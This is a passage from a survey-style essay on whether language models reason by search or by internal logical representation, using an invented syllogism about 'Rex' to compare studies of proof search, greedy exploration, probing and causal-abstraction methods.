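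Rewording the premises tests more directly whether models represent the order internally. Across all line lengths, GPT-4.1 scored 93% when Jiang and Zhai only reshuffled the premises and 84% when they reworded every premise, so that "A is in front of B" became "B is behind A". GPT-5 fell from 94% to 82%. If a model had converted each sentence into a position in an internal line, it should have scored about the same with either wording. Either the models often failed to make this conversion, or their answers depended on the wording.

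Written reasoning eliminated most of GPT-5.4's errors on the original wording for lines of up to 1,024 people. The model averaged 77% without reasoning, 98% at its low reasoning setting and 99.9% at its high setting. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the reworded version at the high setting. Jiang and Zhai reworded the problems differently for that test, so the greater length may not be the only reason for the drop.

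### Broad proofs and deep proofs

Whether written steps help can depend on the kind of proof. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built PITA, a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They then fine-tuned two versions of open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, one that wrote a proof before answering "true" or "false" and one that answered directly. They trained both versions on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

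Tong and colleagues call a collection broad if it has many different statements of a given size, and deep if its proofs have many steps. Models that wrote proofs did better than models that answered directly on the broad collections, but worse on the deep ones. The largest gap was about 50 percentage points in favor of direct answers, for a 7-billion-parameter model on the deepest collection.

A question with a long proof isn't always hard. This helps reconcile the result with both accounts, even though a forward pass has no room for so long a derivation. The deepest collection consists of versions of the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. Formal proofs of such statements can be exponentially long, although a person can settle the basic case by counting. In another narrow collection, the answer depends only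 on whether one formula appears in a list. The direct models must have reached their answers without following the written proof. They could have used a compact representation of the problem or a superficial cue, and we can't determine which from their accuracy.

The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but on deep problems they often failed to stop writing and so gave no verdict. Their training proofs came from a fixed depth-first search and included its dead ends, so the models had learned to write out a search. Their failures on deep problems are therefore poor evidence that they chose branches at random.

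PITA measures breadth by counting statements and doesn't vary the number of options at a fork, so Tong and colleagues also studied a much smaller case. They trained a one-layer transformer to say whether one symbol leads to another in a set of B separate chains, each D symbols long. When the test pairs were farther apart than the training pairs, the accuracy of a model that answered directly fell roughly as 1/B², while a model that first listed a whole chain was unaffected by B. However, the listing model needed a larger H, the number of values representing each token, to fit its training data. The greatest depth it could handle grew only as the square root of H, whereas the direct model's grew in proportion to H. Tong and colleagues attribute this difference to long lists, in which the relevant symbol becomes hard to pick out, and they caution that the larger models may fail for other reasons.

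### Right answers without a proof

A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. At depth 22 of the Prolog study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called nearly every question unprovable, including 91 of the 100 without a proof and 97 of the 100 with one. Only 11% of its correct rejections named the missing fact. GPT-5.5 rejected 84 of the unprovable questions and named the missing fact in 34 of them. The 34 is approximate because Al-Negheimish and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort these explanations, checked only a tenth by hand, and had only the summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning that OpenAI releases. Tong and colleagues also found correct verdicts that followed invalid proofs in PITA.

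Models can also learn subtler shortcuts in training. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on simple logic problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems generated the same way as its training set, but it failed on the same kind of problem when the examples were sampled differently. They concluded that BERT had learned statistical features of the problems instead of the rules of deduction. Some of these features come from logic itself. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules are more likely to have the answer "yes", and a model could beat chance just by counting rules.

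Jiang and Zhai found a shortcut in their own problems by accident. An early version of their generator listed people's names in the order in which they stood in line. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on those problems scored at least 99% for lines of up to 2,048 people. When the names were shuffled, its average score fell to 62% on the original wording and 66% on the reworded version. A larger model that had not been fine-tuned also did better with the names in order, scoring 90.5% compared with 77.3% when they were shuffled.

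A success rate can still rule out an account that predicts a lower one, as the results on DeepRD's easier graphs rule out the blind walker. It is much weaker evidence in favor of an account, because a high score may come from a cue nobody has noticed. Testing a model on problems generated in a different way, as Zhang and colleagues did, can expose such a cue. But a model may pass that test because the new problems contain the same cue, and Zhang and colleagues argue that removing every statistical feature at once isn't feasible.

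## Search in the written reasoning

A chain of thought shows the steps a model wrote, in order, which a success rate does not. If a model works on Rex's problem by writing about dumpuses, then rompuses, then yumpuses and tumpuses, we can trace its route through the search tree and ask what kind of search would produce it.

### Systematic and wandering exploration

Lu and colleagues, whose formula for an unsystematic solver predicts a plateau followed by a steep decline, also define what it would mean to explore systematically. They describe a problem as a set of states, the moves allowed between them, a starting state and one or more goals. A trace is the sequence of states a solver visits. It is systematic if it has three properties:

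- **Validity.** The problem allows every move in the trace.
- **Effectiveness.** The trace reaches at least one goal.
- **Necessity.** Deleting any state, alone or together with others, would make the trace invalid or remove a goal or a dead end from it. A dead end is a state, other than a goal, from which the solver can't directly reach anything new.

Going straight from zumpus to yumpus to tumpus is systematic. Visiting dumpus and rompus first is also systematic if returning to the fork is allowed, because reaching the dead end at rompus rules out that branch. Turning back at dumpus is not systematic, because it neither reaches the goal nor rules anything out.

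The definition applies to a single trace, not to the solver that produced it. A random walker goes straight to tumpus half the time, and each of those traces counts as systematic. A solver that checks every branch and correctly finds no proof fails the effectiveness condition, because there was no goal to reach. Showing that a model searches well therefore takes many traces, although a single trace can reveal a bad search.

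Lu and colleagues tested six reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1, two smaller models trained to imitate it, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. They chose eight tasks with known solution methods:

- counting an element in a sequence
- finding the maximum in a sliding window
- counting islands on a grid
- computing the edit distance between two strings
- clustering points by distance
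- factorizing an integer
- listing every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items
- the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24

The prompts required a fixed notation for each step, so a program could compare the models' traces with correct ones.

They sort the failures into three classes. In an invalid exploration, the model leaves the problem's search space, skips part of it or backtracks to the wrong place. For example, a model counting characters cited positions beyond the end of the string. In an unnecessary exploration, the model repeats possibilities it has already explored. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8 in the 24 Game, one model kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19, and another alternated between two failed ideas until it ran out of tokens. In an evaluation error, the model misjudges or miscalculates its current state. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried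 many combinations in the 24 Game but recalled only a few when asked for a summary. A model that doesn't search at all could also make evaluation errors.

To measure how serious the failures are, Lu and colleagues counted the share of valid orderings that each model listed in the ordering task. This coverage fell for all six models as the number of orderings grew, and it fell faster for smaller models. Coverage measures omissions, not how often each type of error occurs. Output limits can also reduce it, even for a solver that searches flawlessly. The three smallest models could write at most 32,768 tokens, and listing all 5,040 orderings of seven different items would take more than that even at one token per item.

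### Counting the steps a proof didn't need

A trace can be valid and reach its goal but still contain many pointless deductions, like the misleading steps in PrOntoQA. Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, measure this by comparing a model's proof P with the shortest proof P*:

efficiency = |P*| / |P|,

where the bars denote the number of statements in a proof. If we count only facts about Rex, the shortest proof has three statements. A model that also writes that he is a dumpus and a rompus has five, for an efficiency of 60%. Unlike a count of tokens, this measure doesn't penalize a model for being wordy.

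Opedal and colleagues generated grade-school word problems in which about half the premises were irrelevant to the question but still led to further conclusions. They could measure efficiency this way for only two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the others didn't keep to the required format. On the problems that Llama answered correctly, its average efficiency was 60% when the irrelevant premises shared no person or type of object with the question. It was 48% when they mentioned the same person, and 34% when they mentioned the same type of object and a person with a similar description, such as "Bernhard's student" in a question about Bernhard. Llama apparently used overlap with the question as a clue to relevance, which misled it when irrelevant premises shared the question's words. A random walker, by definition, would ignore that overlap.

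*DAG-MATH* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, intended to distinguish inference from search. It represents a written solution as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from that step to every later step that uses it. A solution is logically closed if every step except the final answer is used by at least one later step. The perfect reasoning rate is the share of sampled solutions that are both logically closed and correct.

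Their toy example has two chains that start from the same point, with L points on each chain including the shared one. Only one chain ends in the correct answer. A solver that extends either chain at random reaches the correct answer first half the time. Its solution is perfect only if it never touches the wrong chain, which has probability

(1/2)ᴸ⁻¹,

or 3.1% for L = 6. Accuracy stays at 50% however long the chains are, while the perfect reasoning rate falls toward zero.

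On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 52.4% of the time, but its perfect reasoning rate was only 17.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exploratory branching raises accuracy without a matching gain in sound derivations. However, a single unused remark breaks logical closure, so long solutions are at a disadvantage. If each step before the last has an independent 98% chance of being used later, a 10-step solution has an 83% chance of being closed and a 40-step solution has a 45% chance.

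The results with Gemini's thinking mode are harder to reconcile with their interpretation. In this mode the model reasons at length before it writes its solution, and the measure scores only the solution. Accuracy rose to 64.0% and the perfect reasoning rate to 35.9%. The share of correct solutions that were also closed therefore rose from 32% to 56%. For the smaller Flash-Lite it rose from 43% to 50%. Reasoning at length beforehand made the models' solutions look less like the product of search, probably because the models could leave out their failed attempts. The perfect reasoning rate therefore measures reasonably well how cleanly a model presents a derivation, but it is poor evidence of whether the model searched for it.

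The three definitions also disagree about simple routes through Rex's problem.

| Facts about Rex, in the order written | Systematic | Efficiency | Perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| zumpus, yumpus, tumpus | Yes | 100% | Yes |
| zumpus, dumpus, rompus, yumpus, tumpus | Yes | 60% | No |
| zumpus, dumpus, yumpus, tumpus | No | 75% | No |

A careful depth-first searcher would write the five-fact route if it happened to try the dumpus branch first. Both measures of directness give that search a lower score even though it made no errors. The three-fact route gets the top score on all three measures, even if the model chose the right branch by luck.

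### Which search procedure fits?

Another approach is to predict what particular search procedures would do and see which of them a model's output resembles. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, used puzzles with two, four or six correct solutions, because the solution a model reports is a clue to the order in which it considered the options. In each puzzle, the solver assigns five items to five different values. Their three main models were Qwen3-1.7B, the Allen Institute's Olmo-3.1-32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

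The models strongly favored particular solutions. Over 32 samples of each six-solution puzzle, the most common valid answer made up 58–72% of all valid answers, on average, compared with about 26% if the models had chosen uniformly. But when Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution, the models found it at least 95% of the time on average, even if they rarely chose it otherwise.

Search order can determine the answer. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must each take a different one of three shifts. Ann can work any of them, Ben only the first or second, and Cal only the third. A solver that takes the names in order gives Ann the first shift, Ben the second and Cal the third. A solver that starts with whoever has the fewest options gives Cal the third shift and Ben the first, which leaves Ann the second. Both solvers search systematically and stop at the first complete schedule they find,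 but they find different schedules.

Hou and Tang recorded the predictions of both procedures for 48 new puzzles before they ran the models. Where the predictions differed, 42–48% of answers matched the procedure that starts with the fewest options, and 11–16% matched name order. In another test, reversing the order in which the prompt introduced the possible values raised the share of answers that matched the newly favored solution by 38–42 percentage points. A solver that picked at random among the options would not be affected by their order.

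The fit is far from complete. Hou and Tang modeled the answers as a mixture of eight search procedures and a uniform choice among the solutions, and the uniform choice received 28–48% of the weight. That share isn't necessarily guessing, since it would also include any orderly method missing from their list. The written reasoning gives mixed support. The first assignment a model tried rather than deduced matched the prediction in 18 of 23 traces from Olmo, but in only 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b and 13 of 24 from Qwen3-1.7B.

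*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs models' search from their written reasoning. The researchers had 27 models play four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board until one wins by lining up four. They analyzed the 14 models whose full reasoning traces were available, since commercial developers release only summaries. They used GPT-5 to turn each of 9,696 traces into a tree of the moves and replies that the model had explicitly considered.

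Models with larger trees tended to win more games. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also built larger trees and won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate. Depth, the number of moves it looked ahead, didn't improve the prediction after controlling for breadth, although a comparison of so few models could easily miss a modest effect. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves. Earlier research estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, but it inferred those depths from the moves people made, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

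Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models used the deeper parts of their trees. They gave each position s a score h(s), based on features such as three pieces in a row, and combined it with the scores of later positions:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ V(s′),

where s′ is the next position in the tree that is best for whichever player is to move. At the end of a branch, V(s) is just h(s). With γ = 1, the value of a move depends entirely on where its branches end. With γ = 0, it depends only on the board immediately after the move.

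The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model Chen and colleagues could fit. On turns where the two extreme versions predicted different moves and exactly one was right, the short-sighted version was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times. By this measure, the models choose greedily, based on how good the next position looks, even when they have written out what might follow. But the full-tree version assumes that a player who uses deep analysis combines it in this particular way, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models may rely on other heuristics, such as responding to obvious threats.

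In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found greedy behavior in tasks where a model can learn only through a limited number of queries. In TreeSearch, each query reveals the reward at one point in a hidden tree, and that point must be next to one already explored. Some branches start with high rewards and then level off, while others start low and end much higher. With 48 queries, GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting found 63% of the maximum reward on average. A short program that picked points at random, favoring promising branches, found 96%. Splitting the 48 queries among four separate GPT-5 runs and keeping the best result raised the score to 94%. A single run could have made the same queries, so the gain suggests that GPT-5 committed to a branch too early.

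In another task from JafariRaviz and colleagues, seven of the ten model settings tested scored below 63% of the maximum, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. The model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has satisfied. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition on four variables, which a random guess satisfies with probability 1/16. Over 48 random guesses, the chance of satisfying it at least once is about 95%, so random guessing would average at least 63%. In a failed run the researchers examined, Qwen2.5-7B changed only a few variables at a time, so it stayed close to its initial guess.

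### Random, greedy or systematic

These results are hard to reconcile with a uniform random walk, which would not favor values mentioned early in the prompt or premises that share words with the question. A random walk would also have exceeded the 63% mark on the hidden-conditions task. Greedy search fits the evidence from the games and query tasks better, since the models tend to choose whichever nearby option looks best.

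The studies found different forms of greedy behavior. Chen and colleagues found that models searched shallow trees and that those considering more first moves did better. In TreeSearch, JafariRaviz and colleagues saw a model follow one branch all the way down and neglect the others. The tasks may explain the difference. Looking ahead in a board game means imagining the opponent's replies, which becomes less reliable with each move. TreeSearch gives a real reward at every step, which encourages the model to keep going. Unlike in a proof, the model in TreeSearch can't deduce from the prompt which branch is good.

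Lu and colleagues' finding that models wander also seems to contradict the orderly search that Hou and Tang describe. Both could be right, because Hou and Tang used small puzzles and asked for only one solution. A model could start a depth-first search correctly and report the first solution it finds, but begin to skip and repeat things if it had to continue through hundreds of other solutions, as Lu and colleagues' ordering task requires.

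### Whether the text determines the answer

All of this evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation that produced their answers. Chen and colleagues tested this connection in three models by deleting parts of the written reasoning, giving the rest back to the model and checking whether it chose a different move. The table shows the share of turns on which the model changed its move.

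| What they deleted | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Conclusion and all analysis of the longest rejected option | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Conclusion and all analysis of the chosen move except its immediate consequences | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Conclusion and other analysis of the chosen move, keeping both immediate and deeper consequences | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

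Deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changed the choice, so the text clearly matters. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move's immediate consequences undid most of that effect, and also restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference. With the shallower paragraphs in place, most of the lookahead in these traces was therefore unnecessary for the final choice.

This doesn't prove that the lookahead had no effect. A model may work through a long line of play and then write a short paragraph calling the first move strong. If the deletion leaves that paragraph in place, the text still contains the result of the lookahead. A better test would delete the lookahead as the model writes it, then have the model write the later paragraphs without that text.

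The top row of the table also shows that the models still chose their original move 40–68% of the time without any of the written analysis of it. They may have recovered the move from the remaining text, which included an initial scan of the board for threats, or worked it out within the forward pass.

Hou and Tang tested when models choose an answer by cutting traces off at successive points and sampling 16 continuations from each. In the median case, at least 90% of the continuations gave the original answer once the model had written 40–80% of its reasoning, depending on the model and the number of solutions. A model can therefore keep writing after its answer is nearly fixed, and counting the branches in its trace would then overstate the search behind the answer. The count can also be too low, because any branches the model compares within a forward pass don't appear in the text.

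## What counts as an internal representation of a logical relation

Much of the remaining evidence comes from models' activations, where it is easy to find something to call a representation. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) complains that machine learning researchers use the word for almost anything that lies causally between a network's input and its output. By that standard, any model that answers the question about Rex would count as representing the relations in it.

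### Four ways to hold the premises

A model that has processed the passage about Rex might hold it in any of these forms, or in several at once.

| Encoding | What the model stores | What is cheap | What is left to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | The words of each premise | Repeating a premise | What the sentences imply, including the one-hop conclusions |
| Links | zumpus → yumpus, zumpus → dumpus, yumpus → tumpus, dumpus → rompus | One-hop questions, however someone words them | Longer chains and the choice at each fork |
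| Reachable sets | zumpus: yumpus, dumpus, tumpus, rompus; yumpus: tumpus; dumpus: rompus | Yes-or-no questions at any distance | The route, for a model that must write a proof |
| Positions | A place for each category on one or more scales | Comparing any two categories | The route, and where to place each new category |

Finding links in a model's activations doesn't favor either account, since a model searching at random would need them too. Finding reachable sets and positions would be better evidence that the model represents logical structure, although it could still have built them by searching.

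Reachable sets take up more room than links or positions. A line of 1,024 categories needs 1,023 links or 1,024 positions, but 523,776 reachable pairs. The sets are also harder to update. The new premise "every tumpus is a wumpus" adds one link, but the model would have to add wumpus to the sets of zumpus, yumpus and tumpus. If the passage also stated that every zumpus is a tumpus, the sets would stay the same, so they don't distinguish a shortest proof of one hop from one of two.

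Positions are compact, but a single scale works only when the categories form a line. Suppose a model puts zumpus at 0, yumpus and dumpus at 1, and tumpus and rompus at 2, and treats higher categories as including lower ones. It would then conclude that every yumpus is a rompus, which doesn't follow. Two numbers per category solve the problem:

zumpus (0, 0), yumpus (1, 3), tumpus (2, 4), dumpus (3, 1), rompus (4, 2).

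Now every X is a Y if each of Y's two numbers is larger than X's corresponding number. This rule correctly doesn't make every yumpus a rompus or every rompus a yumpus. More complex sets of premises can require more than two numbers per category.

### Reading a relation from the activations

To look for these encodings, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property. Yetman defines this as mutual information. For activations R and a property z,

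I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z before anyone looks at the activations and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If Rex is a tumpus in half of all prompts, H(z) is one bit.

This is a very weak requirement. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations to different prompts, if we ignore rounding. The activations then determine the prompt, and the prompt determines whether Rex is a tumpus, so H(z | R) is zero. An untrained model's activations therefore carry the full bit, and a powerful enough probe could recover the premises from them and do the deduction itself.

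For this reason researchers often use linear probes, which compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Even a linear probe can do some deduction. Suppose a model stores each link as a separate 1 or 0. A probe that adds the values for zumpus → yumpus and yumpus → tumpus and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5 will correctly identify the two-hop relation zumpus → tumpus, even if the model never computed it.

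This trick fails on problems with two possible routes. Suppose a prompt can state any of the links zumpus → yumpus, yumpus → tumpus, zumpus → dumpus and dumpus → tumpus. Rex is a tumpus if the prompt states both links through yumpus or both links through dumpus, but not if it states only the two links from zumpus or only the two links to tumpus. Together, the two "yes" prompts contain the same four links as the two "no" prompts, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total. No threshold can therefore put both "yes" prompts above it and both "no" prompts below it. If a linear probe succeeds on such problems, the network has probably already combined some of the links.

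A probe can also memorize. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. To check a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no basis in language, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which label goes with which word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For Rex, the control could label each ordered pair of invented words by coin flip and keep that label fixed across prompts. A probe that scores 95% on the real relation and 55% on the random labels is probably reading something from the model. If it scores 93% on the random labels instead, it may have memorized both.

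Control tasks don't detect whether a probe is deducing the relation from stored links, because their random labels can't be deduced from those links. Testing the probe on an untrained copy of the model helps, because if it does equally well on both, its success on the trained model isn't evidence that training produced the encoding. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be.

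### Use, generalization, structure and error

A model may carry information that it never uses. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available where someone printed it. Nobody uses the map to guide their behavior toward ink, so it represents streets and not ink. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and they could misrepresent it.

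To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the model's activations. Wiping out a whole layer would probably change the answer about tumpuses, but it would show only that the model needs that layer. Editing only what encodes "every zumpus is a tumpus" should change the answer about tumpuses but not the one about rompuses. Harding judges use relative to a particular task. Yetman is stricter and requires the same state to explain behavior across tasks, so a model's encoding of Rex's categories should help it answer yes-or-no questions, list everything Rex is and write the proof.

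The encoding should also work for new terms and new combinations. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They offered this as a challenge to neural networks, which might learn one without the other. Similarly, a model that can use "every zumpus is a yumpus" should also be able to use "every yumpus is a zumpus" and draw different conclusions from each. It should do this equally well with other invented words. A model that has memorized particular prompts would fail when the words or their order changed.

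A model could behave systematically using either links or reachable sets, so systematic behavior isn't enough to identify the encoding. Which encoding a model uses depends on how its internal states relate to one another. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes two ways of carrying information that matter in cognitive science. One is correlation, as between smoke and fire. The other is structural correspondence, as when relations among the parts of a map match relations among the places it depicts. A separate yes-or-no signal for each pair of categories could correlate perfectly with the facts. Numerical positions also correspond structurally to the categories, because the numbers and the categories have the same order.

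Yetman describes an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that tests for such structure by examining a model's outputs. They gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical color codes with color names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colors from elsewhere. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the codes, so that every pairing changed but the distances between colors stayed the same, it scored 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it scored 13%. Although it was usually wrong, the model evidently relied on the relations among the colors and not just on familiar pairings.

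Harding's last criterion is that the state can be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the general point that a representation may be false, whereas information about a cause is always true. A warm rock and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer can get it wrong, because only it has the function of showing the temperature. Yetman rejects error as a requirement because whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure. A driver whose map is accurate only about highways will do well on highways, and a driver who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost.

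There are good reasons to leave errors out of the definition of an internal representation, but they are still useful evidence for one. Suppose a probe trained on the true answers outputs "not a tumpus" on exactly the prompts where the model wrongly answers that Rex isn't one. We wouldn't expect a probe that deduced the relation from the premises by itself to repeat the model's mistakes. The comparison must be between problems of equal difficulty, because the probe and the model may both do worse on long problems for unrelated reasons.

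### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) turns several of these demands into a formal test. It describes an algorithm as a set of variables and rules for computing each variable from others. A network implements the algorithm if researchers can translate its states into values of those variables and changing a state has the effect that the algorithm's rules imply.

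A simple algorithm for Rex has two variables. A is 1 if every zumpus is a yumpus, and B is 1 if every yumpus is a tumpus. The answer is "yes" only if both are 1. To test B, researchers run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt that says "every yumpus is a lorpus" instead. They then copy the activations that supposedly encode B from the second run into the first. With A = 1 and B = 0, the algorithm outputs "no", so the model should too, although the original prompt supports "yes". If they copy the activations for A instead, the answer should stay "yes", because A is 1 in both runs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

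In symbols, let L be the network, H the algorithm, i a change to the network and ω(i) the matching change to the algorithm. If τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, the requirement is

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then changing the algorithm.

A trained network rarely keeps each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In earlier experiments, researchers found no group of neurons that behaved like these intermediate results. When Geiger and colleagues rotated the axes along which they measured the activations, they found the variables and the swaps worked. Their method, distributed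 alignment search, learns the rotation by trial swaps.

The test depends heavily on which translations are allowed. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limits on the translation, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. Their proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, that different inputs give different activations at every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. Such a translation can identify the prompt from the activations, look up the value the algorithm requires, and choose new activations that yield the required output. In Rex's case, it could make a model appear to contain complete reachable sets when it stores only sentences.

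They also found this problem in practice. In one passage from their language task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must supply "Juana". With a complex nonlinear translation, swaps had the predicted result 100% of the time even in Pythia models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the translation itself must have produced most of this result. This finding goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

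Restricting translations to linear ones, such as rotations, helped considerably. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of the linear translation rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how even a linear translation can mislead by joining two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates the inputs and one that influences the output. In the Rex example, one direction might record whether the word "tumpus" occurs among the premises, and another might make the model more likely to answer "yes". A swap that links them would seem to control a variable for "Rex is a tumpus" that the model never computes.

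Researchers tested a candidate variable for carrying the one when Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. Using a transformation slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found two dimensions in which swapping the model's state gave strong control over the tens digit. Removing these dimensions, however, lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model probably didn't need that variable to add, although a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Swapping shows that a state can control the answer, so it should be combined with removal, which helps show whether the model relies on that state.

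Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality result and keep their definition. In their view, a convoluted translation still gives real control over the network, so the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they say such a translation lacks explanatory value, which depends on predicting what the network will do with new inputs. The 2025 experiments support this reply, because the translation for the mango passages failed on names absent from its training data. A study of Rex's categories could apply the same standard by learning a translation on some invented words and proof shapes, freezing it, and testing it on others.

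### Deleting one link

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to state candidate algorithms in advance and test them against a model's attention, activations and behavior when parts are removed. The four encodings can be tested this way with a single edit, which deletes the relation between yumpus and tumpus inside the model but leaves the prompt about Rex unchanged. The answer to all three questions in the table was "yes" before the edit, and the table is based on the assumption that the model answers "no" when it finds no support.

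| Encoding | Edit | Is every yumpus a tumpus? | Is Rex a tumpus? | Is Rex a rompus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Erase the stored sentence | No | No | Yes |
| Links | Remove yumpus → tumpus | No | No | Yes |
| Reachable sets | Remove tumpus from the completed set of yumpus | No | Yes | Yes |
| Positions | Move tumpus from (2, 4) to (2, 2.5) | No | Yes | Yes |

If the model stores reachable sets, Rex remains a tumpus because zumpus's set has its own entry for tumpus. If it stores positions, Rex remains a tumpus because both of tumpus's numbers are still larger than zumpus's. In either case, the model answers that Rex is a tumpus even though the only route to that conclusion is gone, a combination of answers that no search through the links could produce.

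Two further changes separate the rows that look alike. The first is to state the premise twice, as "every yumpus is a tumpus" and "all yumpuses are tumpuses", which distinguishes sentences from links. Erasing one stored sentence should then change nothing, but removing the link should still change both answers about tumpuses. The second is to keep moving tumpus in the same direction, which distinguishes reachable sets from positions. At (2, 1.5), both of rompus's numbers are larger than tumpus's, so the model should start to output that every tumpus is a rompus, whereas removing entries from a reachable set can only take conclusions away.

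The layer where researchers make the edit also matters. If a model builds reachable sets gradually, removing tumpus from the set of yumpus in an early layer should change both answers about tumpuses, because the set of zumpus doesn't contain tumpus yet. The same removal in a later layer should change only the answer about yumpuses. This difference would be good evidence for the mixed account.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Later layers could restore the link by rereading the sentence, which is still in the prompt, or the model could hold a second copy of the link elsewhere. An edit that is too crude could also disrupt all the answers, so it matters that the answer about rompuses survives. As a further check, deleting dumpus → rompus in the same way should reverse the pattern. A random walker and a systematic searcher would both lose the two tumpus answers if they worked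 from links, so the test can identify what a model stores but not how well it searches.

### Prediction without representation

Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic. First, the model's probabilities for the next token should shift by no more than a small amount ε when a change to the prompt preserves its logic, such as reordering the premises. Second, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ when y follows from x by a rule such as modus ponens. Højer holds that even good scores would show only that the model's predictions are stable.

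Better behavior alone would therefore not change Højer's mind. But Højer also says that nobody knows whether language models can enforce logical structure even in principle, and an experiment could provide evidence on that. If deleting one link changed exactly the conclusions that depend on it, across new words and new proof shapes, it would be hard to argue that the model has no internal counterpart of the rule.

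Kambhampati's approximate-retrieval hypothesis is easier to test. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models mostly "are not learning the algorithm" for a task but draw on an ever larger stock of examples. If models reliably solved problems very different from any example, that would count against his hypothesis. Yetman cites a version of this test on a small GPT trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. When researchers withheld a quarter of the game tree from training, the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, compared with 99.99% for a model trained on games from the whole tree. An exact look-up table would have had no entry for many of those positions.

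A retrieval system that accepts near matches could handle some inputs it has never seen. Yetman imagines a translator that has never seen "kitty" but translates it as *chaton* because it shares pairs of letters with "kitten". He argues that this translator still relies on representations, because it compares the input with stored representations of letter pairs. The disagreement is then about which features a model matches. If it matches prompts by their wording, it should do worse when someone renames the categories and rephrases the premises. A model that matches prompts by how the premises link the categories already represents part of the logical structure.

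## Small models trained on random walks through a graph of facts

The premises about Rex are in the prompt, but a model can also draw conclusions from facts it learned in training and stores in its weights. Wang and colleagues base their theory of such reasoning on random walks in the training data. These differ from the random steps in the search account, which a model takes while it answers. A model could learn from random walks and still not choose its steps at random when it answers.

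Wang and colleagues treat ordinary text as a record of walks through a graph of facts. A passage might mention that A is B's son and then that B is C's son. A model trained on many such passages could learn which chains of facts tend to connect two things, and infer that A is C's grandson even if no text states it.

### An answer as a sum over paths

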